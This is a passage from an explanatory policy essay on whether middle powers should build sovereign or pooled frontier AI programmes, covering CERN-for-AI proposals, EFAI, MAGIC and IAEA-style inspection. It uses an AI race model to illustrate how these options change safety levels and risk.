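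If Leicht is right, governments have the least reason to fund the programmes that don't affect the race. A programme does not weaken the leader's precautions only while it fails to achieve what Leicht thinks would justify it.

*Against Comparative Advantage*, by a former member of Britain's Foundation Model Taskforce, instead argues for sovereign models that stay below the frontier and serve as a fallback if access to American models becomes severely limited. Such models could also improve a country's bargaining position, since a customer with an alternative is harder to pressure. Winter-Levy and colleagues would seek leverage in parts of the supply chain that the leaders can't easily replace. They argue that this would help in almost any future, whether or not the best models stay far ahead of cheap alternatives. On either view, a country can reduce its dependence without becoming a close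 second.

Leicht's project would be much harder to reconcile with a safe race. It would be a coalition of democracies, probably starting with the EU, Canada and Australia, and he thinks it might deploy a frontier model about two years after launch if things went well. To stop Washington from blocking its chip purchases, the coalition would threaten to withhold chipmaking machines and materials that American companies need. The threat might work, but it would also make allies more hostile to each other. In the earlier example, an ally at 0.8 with an enmity of 0.25 left the leader's safety level at 0.3. If the dispute doubled that enmity to 0.5, the leader's safety level could be no higher than 0.1/0.5, or 0.2.

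A public project might be more careful than a private company. Leicht expects it to face less pressure to win consumers and please investors, and in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a cautious public competitor can make others safer. But this project would start years behind, and its funding would be at risk whenever a member government changed its mind. Leicht lists roughly $500 billion in costs, including $80 billion to limit political opposition but nothing specifically for safety research. Officials from each country would also have to warn their governments when their demands risked slowing the project. A project built this way would have most of the motives for cutting corners that the race models describe.

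The danger is mostly hypothetical for now. Leicht says sceptics can read his plan as a demonstration that it would never work, and he doesn't expect governments to pay for it. Governments might reconsider after another cut-off, though. A US government that wants to avoid a third serious competitor has some reason to keep its allies' access secure.

### Whether more countries make limits harder to agree

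Rendall and colleagues point to the "unilateralist's curse". When several parties can each take a dangerous step alone, the least cautious one may decide the outcome for everyone. Suppose each country able to build a dangerous system has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe, and that their mistakes are independent. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 19% with two countries and 41% with five. Real governments would share some evidence and therefore some mistakes, so the increase would probably be smaller.

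Only countries that can build the system count in this calculation. An agreement between the United States and China could cover nearly all frontier development today without India or Saudi Arabia signing it. The agreement would have to include any middle power that reached the frontier, and that country could demand concessions for joining. Fudenberg and Koh found that extra competitors need not prevent a stop. However, each new member is another government that the others must monitor and trust.

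Some middle powers already matter to an agreement for other reasons. The Netherlands, for example, is home to ASML, which makes the machines used to produce the most advanced chips. Leicht warns that countries with this kind of leverage might try to halt AI development if they felt threatened enough. They would still have that leverage if they gave up a national model.

More countries may also come to matter in the race over time. Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms eventually to let people develop superintelligence on widely accessible hardware. A government with its own data centres and experienced researchers would then be among the first able to try. This is a reason to worry about programmes that look harmless today, but a rather weak reason to stop them, because the same hardware would let many companies and other groups try too.

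More participants could even help. Leicht thinks middle powers that built up their strength by pursuing their own interests might one day become a third centre of influence over advanced AI. It is hard to predict whether they would use that influence to ask for limits or for a larger share of the market.

### Safety institutes and national models

National AI capacity might also improve safety by giving governments the people and equipment they need for an AI safety institute, a public body that tests advanced models and researches their risks. Britain is a useful case because it considered building a national model and chose not to.

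*Against Comparative Advantage*, written by a former member of the British government's Foundation Model Taskforce, says the taskforce considered a state-built "BritGPT" and decided that it was not a good use of taxpayers' money. The taskforce then became the world's first AI safety institute. Now called the AI Security Institute, it tests American companies' models before release, although the British state has never built a frontier model. A country therefore does not need a sovereign model to have a safety institute.

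An institute needs skilled staff, some computing power and access to the models. A national laboratory could train people who later become testers, but it could just as easily hire testers away. Leicht's project would pay its senior researchers $5–8 million a year, which no public institute could match. Britain started with advantages that many countries lack, including strong universities and the researchers around DeepMind, the London company that Google bought in 2014. A country without such a base might need to invest in skills before it could copy the British approach, though it could build those skills without training a large model.

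Testing a finished model takes far less computing power than creating one, and developers can often run the model on their own servers while outsiders examine it. An institute could use public data centres for research that needs its own hardware. Sovereign computing power would more plausibly help here than a sovereign model, and shared European facilities could serve several institutes.

Access is the hardest of the three to secure, because it depends on the developer and ultimately on the developer's government. An order as broad as the one in June could prevent a foreign institute from testing the models that worry it most. Owning a weaker model would not fix this, because testing it would reveal little about a newer American one. Owning one might add some bargaining power, but a written guarantee of access for testers would address the problem more directly and cost much less.

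Even with access, an institute can't make a foreign company act on what it finds. Leicht doubts that middle powers can have much influence over frontier development in the United States or China. He points to repeated delays in enforcing the EU's AI Act and expects that American companies would turn to their own government if a foreign rule became too burdensome. His examples are mostly laws and treaties, which companies have reason to resist. Developers may be more willing to accept voluntary testing, since they may want to learn about a dangerous flaw before their customers do. But they can still ignore the warning, especially if fixing the flaw would mean releasing the model after a rival.

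Leicht would rather safety experts in middle powers concentrate on protecting their own countries from misuse. An institute can help with that without changing anyone's development plans. If testers find that a forthcoming model is unusually good at breaking into computer networks, their government can warn banks and hospitals before criminals can use it.

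## Proposals for a CERN for AI

Middle powers that cannot afford a frontier programme alone might build one together. Supporters often call this idea a CERN for AI, after the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that twelve European countries founded in 1954. Chatham House notes that CERN lets its members do fundamental research that none of them could pay for alone. Its founding treaty commits the members to funding it and requires it to publish its results and stay out of military work, and the members' scientists share its accelerators. Proposals for an AI version differ in whether they copy the pooled money, the treaty, the shared facilities or the open results.

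### Four uses of the label

The Simon Institute, a Geneva think tank, has catalogued 14 proposals and three existing projects that use the label. It covers at least four different things:

- A publicly funded laboratory that competes with commercial developers. This adds a competitor to the race, though perhaps a more careful one.
- An international institute that tests models for safety. It would build no frontier models, so it adds no competitor.
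- Shared European computing power. CLAIRE's *CERN for AI* is a call for publicly owned AI infrastructure from a network of European laboratories, which has promoted the idea since 2018.
- A joint project to build frontier models. This reduces the number of competitors only if the members give up their own programmes.

A joint project also wouldn't have to develop frontier models. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposes an "AI Safety Project" that would bring together leading researchers and engineers to work on safety.

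Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, favours a joint developer but leaves much of the plan open. *My recent lecture at Berkeley* lists the undecided questions, including which countries would take part, who would make the decisions, and whether the project would start from scratch or build on existing companies. The last question probably matters most for the race, because a project that starts from scratch adds a laboratory, while one that absorbs existing companies could remove several.

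### The Centre for Future Generations plan

One of the most detailed plans, *CERN for AI* (Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, 2024), comes from the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels. It proposes a European institution to develop trustworthy general-purpose AI, at an estimated cost of €31.5 billion over three years. About €24.5 billion would go on data centres, including €13 billion for 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 "superchips". Another €4.5 billion would pay 3,000 staff an average of €500,000 a year. The chips would be housed on no more than five campuses, because chips training a model together must exchange data very quickly.

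Juijn and colleagues thought this would make Europe competitive with the leading companies by 2026, but the frontier advanced faster than they expected. Each superchip contains two Blackwell chips, so the plan would provide 400,000 Blackwell chips, about 13% of what Leicht now thinks a new frontier project would need. Its budget is about 7% of his cost estimate. A laboratory of this size would now be well behind the leaders, and it would soon need more money because AI chips last about four years.

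The plan depends only partly on catching up. Juijn and colleagues advise against trying to outdo American companies using the same methods. They would split the computing power among three to ten research programmes on neglected approaches, such as AI systems with mathematically guaranteed limits on their behaviour, or tools for understanding what happens inside a model. They argue that private companies mostly copy each other and are unlikely to find a trustworthy design that way. The laboratory could still train large models, partly to earn money and gain experience.

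*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) proposes how governments might run such an institution. Each member country would send one political representative to a governing board. A country's vote would depend partly on how much it had invested, and major decisions would need a weighted supermajority. The board would appoint the executive director and approve important decisions about scaling up and releasing models, but it would stay out of daily work.

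Two groups of independent experts would advise the board. One would audit whether the laboratory was keeping to its mission and publish some of its findings. The other would advise on larger training runs and releases, and check that staff followed the safety rules. These rules would become stricter once a model passed set thresholds, for example in synthetic biology. This is more outside scrutiny than a company usually accepts, but politicians who had promised their voters a European success would still make the final decision on a release.

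Most of the research would be open, with only basic protection. Models above a risk threshold would move to a guarded tier, at level 3 or 4 on RAND's five-level security scale. A laboratory at level 4 can probably stop most standard operations by the most capable state hackers. Only level 5 might stop those states' highest-priority operations, and Juijn and colleagues accept that the laboratory may later need level 5.

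The founders would be countries in the EU and the wider European Economic Area, plus Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Full members would pay more than partial members, but they could vote and use the guarded tier. Partial members could work only on less sensitive projects. Members could suspend or expel any member that shared technology without permission. Companies would contribute money and turn the research into products, so the laboratory would work alongside existing developers rather than replace them.

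Petropoulos and colleagues would use a Joint Undertaking, a type of public-private body under EU law, rather than a treaty, because it is quicker to set up. EuroHPC, the EU's joint supercomputing body, began operating ten months after the Commission proposed it. CERN took almost four and a half years from the first public proposal to ratification, according to an informal history by Seifert.

### What the EU has built so far

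European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said in February 2025 that she had "launched the idea of a CERN of AI". By late 2026 the EU had several separate projects, including the gigafactories, a research scheme called RAISE and a competition to train one large model. The European Commission's *Turning strategy into action* (2026) announced the competition in February. The EUROPA consortium won it with a plan for an open-source model in all 24 official EU languages, according to Digital Watch's *EU selects EUROPA consortium to build multilingual frontier AI model*. Entrants had to propose a model with more than 400 billion parameters, and SK Telecom's consortium in South Korea has already trained a model above that size.

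The European Frontier AI Initiative comes closer to a joint laboratory. In *Frontier AI initiative*, the Centre for Future Generations described it as the best-funded non-profit AI initiative in the world and expected France, Germany and the Commission to launch it in early 2026. But Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning* that in February its planners had still not settled its funding, location or leadership. They wanted a non-profit laboratory for research that is too early for companies to sell, with AI agents among its first subjects.

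On 2 December 2026 seven countries and the European Commission launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), a laboratory much like the proposed CERN for AI. The countries are Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland, and they will combine public computing power with private investment, according to Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). Private partners have committed €800 million over five years (Libnanews, *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI*, 2026). According to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*, initial funding is more than €1 billion and work is expected to start in the second quarter of 2027.

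Some of the people who first called for a CERN for AI think the Commission has misused the name. Hoos and Irgens, who lead the research network CAIRNE (formerly CLAIRE), accused it early in 2026 of "playing with words" when it compared the gigafactories and a set of research grants to CERN. They attribute CERN's success to six features:

- An international treaty gives it legitimacy and financial stability.
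- It takes only public money, and no company, single country or body such as the Commission controls it.
- Each member sends both a scientist and a political delegate to its governing body.
- Its funding is large and can last for decades.
- People and equipment are concentrated in one place.
- Researchers come for a time and take what they learn back home.

EFAI resembles CERN more than a chain of data centres does, since several governments founded it together to create a laboratory. But it relies on private money, and its five-year commitment is short by CERN's standards. The Centre for Future Generations plan also doesn't match the CERN model, because it has private funders, a basis in EU law and a board of political representatives.

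Hoos and Irgens are mainly concerned with scientific strength and European independence. EFAI's effect on the race depends more on its size than on whether it deserves to be called a CERN for AI. Its initial funding is roughly a thirtieth of what Juijn and colleagues wanted in 2024, and even that amount would be too little today, so EFAI is very unlikely to make American developers speed up.

### One developer for the whole world

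The Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), a much more radical joint project proposed in 2023, would be the only institution in the world allowed to build the most advanced AI. Member countries would ban everyone else from training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, much as governments already control uranium. MAGIC would work under tight security, release a breakthrough only after showing it to be safe, and share the benefits among member countries.

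The European plans would add a developer and let the others continue, whereas MAGIC would end the race by banning every competitor. If governments could enforce the ban, most of the pressure to race would disappear even if nobody built the laboratory. Without the ban, MAGIC would be one more competing laboratory, and it would be slow if it kept its commitment to prove each result safe.

The laboratory might still help sustain the agreement. A country that gives up its own frontier programme loses less if it has a share in a joint one, so it has less reason to cheat. But the United States and China have the most to give up, and neither has shown any sign of wanting to hand its best developers to an international body.

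### Pooling in the race model

In the 2013 race model, pooling can reduce or increase risk. The calculations here illustrate how the model works and are not estimates of real risks.

Suppose five national programmes know nothing about anyone's capability, and enmity and the capability range are both 1. The risk of disaster is then 80%, as in the earlier table. If three of them merge into one, three teams remain, each takes a third of full precautions, and the risk falls to 67%. If the same three countries set up a joint laboratory but also keep their own programmes, there are six teams and the risk rises to 83%.

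In the earlier public-information example, the leader has a capability of 0.9 and the runner-up 0.6. Suppose three smaller programmes, at 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, are also racing. If these three merged into one with a capability of 0.8, the winner's safety level would fall from 0.3 to 0.1, and the risk of disaster would rise from 70% to 90%. There would be fewer teams, but the risk would rise as much as if a newcomer had entered at 0.8.

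In this second case, the effect depends on how strong the merged programme becomes. If it stays below 0.6, it has no effect. Between 0.6 and 1.2, it makes the race closer, whether it finishes just behind the old leader or just ahead. Only above 1.2, on a scale that goes that high, would it lead by more than the old leader did. EFAI looks likely to stay below 0.6, while Leicht's coalition would aim for the dangerous range between 0.6 and 1.2. As with any allied newcomer, good relations with the leader would reduce the harm.

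A merger between the two leading teams has the opposite effect. If the teams at 0.9 and 0.6 merge and are at least as capable together as the leader was alone, their nearest rival is the programme at 0.4. The winner can then keep its safety level at 0.5 or higher, so the risk falls from 70% to 50% or less. The most helpful merger would therefore be between the two front-runners, in practice the United States and China.

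If all developers merge into one, as under MAGIC, that developer has no competitors. The no-information formula then gives full precautions and zero risk, because the model assumes that full precautions make AI completely safe. Juijn and colleagues call trustworthy AI an unsolved scientific problem. If they are right, a single developer would face no competitive pressure to hurry but could still cause a disaster by mistake.

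### Objections to a joint laboratory

The most obvious objection to a European CERN for AI is that it would add another laboratory to the race unless other developers close or pause. Governments could address this by requiring members to give up their national programmes, but they would find it much harder to close a private company such as Mistral.

Supporters can also reply that the new laboratory would not behave like a competitor. Reddel and Pataki, in *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, expect it to avoid many of the dangerous pressures on companies because it would serve society rather than shareholders. The result from Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues about cautious public entrants supports this expectation. But Reddel and Pataki also warn that this may be the EU's last chance to catch up. At the end of the Paris summit where seven countries launched EFAI, President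 Macron said "we are clearly convinced that we can win this race", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race*. A laboratory can be careful under such expectations, but its directors would have to disappoint the politicians who fund it whenever caution slowed the work.

A CERN for AI that trained frontier models would also find it difficult to be as open as CERN. CERN can publish everything partly because its founders excluded dangerous work, and training frontier models would be work of that kind. Seifert thinks the United States supported CERN in part because a European laboratory without reactors would advance science while slowing the spread of nuclear weapons, though he describes his account as a patchwork of inferences.

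The two-tier design of Juijn and colleagues is a sensible reply, but it would keep the results of the most important research secret. It also may not be secure enough, because a laboratory with staff from many countries, some of whom later return home, has more openings for theft than a closed company. If a hostile state stole the best model, it would close the gap with the leader, and under the public-information rule the leader would then cut its precautions.

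The United States and China may also stay out. Their absence would matter a great deal if the purpose is a safer race, because they lead it, but hardly at all if the purpose is European independence. CERN itself began without either superpower of the time as a member. A joint AI laboratory without the United States and China could share its safety research with everyone, which would be useful if their companies adopted it, but it could not slow those companies down.

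Finally, pooling concentrates power. Under MAGIC, the leaders of one institution would control the most powerful technology, with no competitor to expose their mistakes or offer an alternative. A European laboratory that was one of several would be less worrying, and supporters argue that a handful of American executives already have too much control. Petropoulos and colleagues rely on public audits, expert boards and voting rules to keep the laboratory accountable. But they would leave the governing board without formal outside oversight, and weighted votes would favour the countries that paid most.

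### An inspection body instead

The main alternative to a CERN for AI is a body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sets nuclear safety standards and sends inspectors to check that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. Such a body would not build AI models. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* describes a similar "Advanced AI Governance Organization", which would set international standards, help countries apply them and possibly monitor compliance. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have called for something like the IAEA.

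The argument for inspectors is that a lack of enforcement is a bigger problem in the AI race than a lack of research. Many existing initiatives rely on voluntary commitments or broad principles, and researchers cited in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) point out that advanced AI faces less oversight than other high-risk industries.

The race model shows why enforcement could reduce risk more than a merger. If inspectors could make every team keep its safety level at 0.5 or above, the risk in the no-information example with five programmes would fall from 80% to 50%, compared with 67% after the merger. A sixth programme would no longer raise the risk, because no team could cut its precautions below that level.

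A binding minimum safety level has a larger effect when capabilities are public. If the leader's capability is 0.9 and the runner-up's is 0.6, the leader could raise its safety level from 0.3 to 0.8 and still win, because the runner-up could not reduce its own below the minimum of 0.5. The risk would fall from 70% to 20%. If the three smaller programmes merged and reached a capability of 0.8, the leader could still keep its safety level at 0.6. A binding minimum protects a careful leader from reckless rivals, so it can help whether or not countries pool their programmes.

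These figures assume that inspectors can measure safety and catch every violation. Nuclear inspectors look for uranium and plutonium, which are physical and fairly hard to hide. AI inspectors could count chips and watch large data centres, but there is no agreed measure of how safe a model is, and a copied model fits on ordinary storage devices. Inspectors also have no power over a government that decides to leave. North Korea expelled the IAEA's inspectors in 2002 and tested a nuclear weapon four years later. Fudenberg and Koh also find that faster monitoring can sometimes make a joint stop harder, so the design needs care.

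The United States and China would have to admit inspectors to their most valuable laboratories. That is a lot to ask, but less than MAGIC would require, because each country would keep its own companies and their profits. Middle powers could prepare for such an agreement without American or Chinese consent by pooling money for a testing institute, the second of the four meanings in the Simon Institute's catalogue. Juijn and colleagues include a small version in their plan, a unit that would assess risks from AI models and report them to governments. The unit would need access to other developers' models, but not a frontier model of its own.
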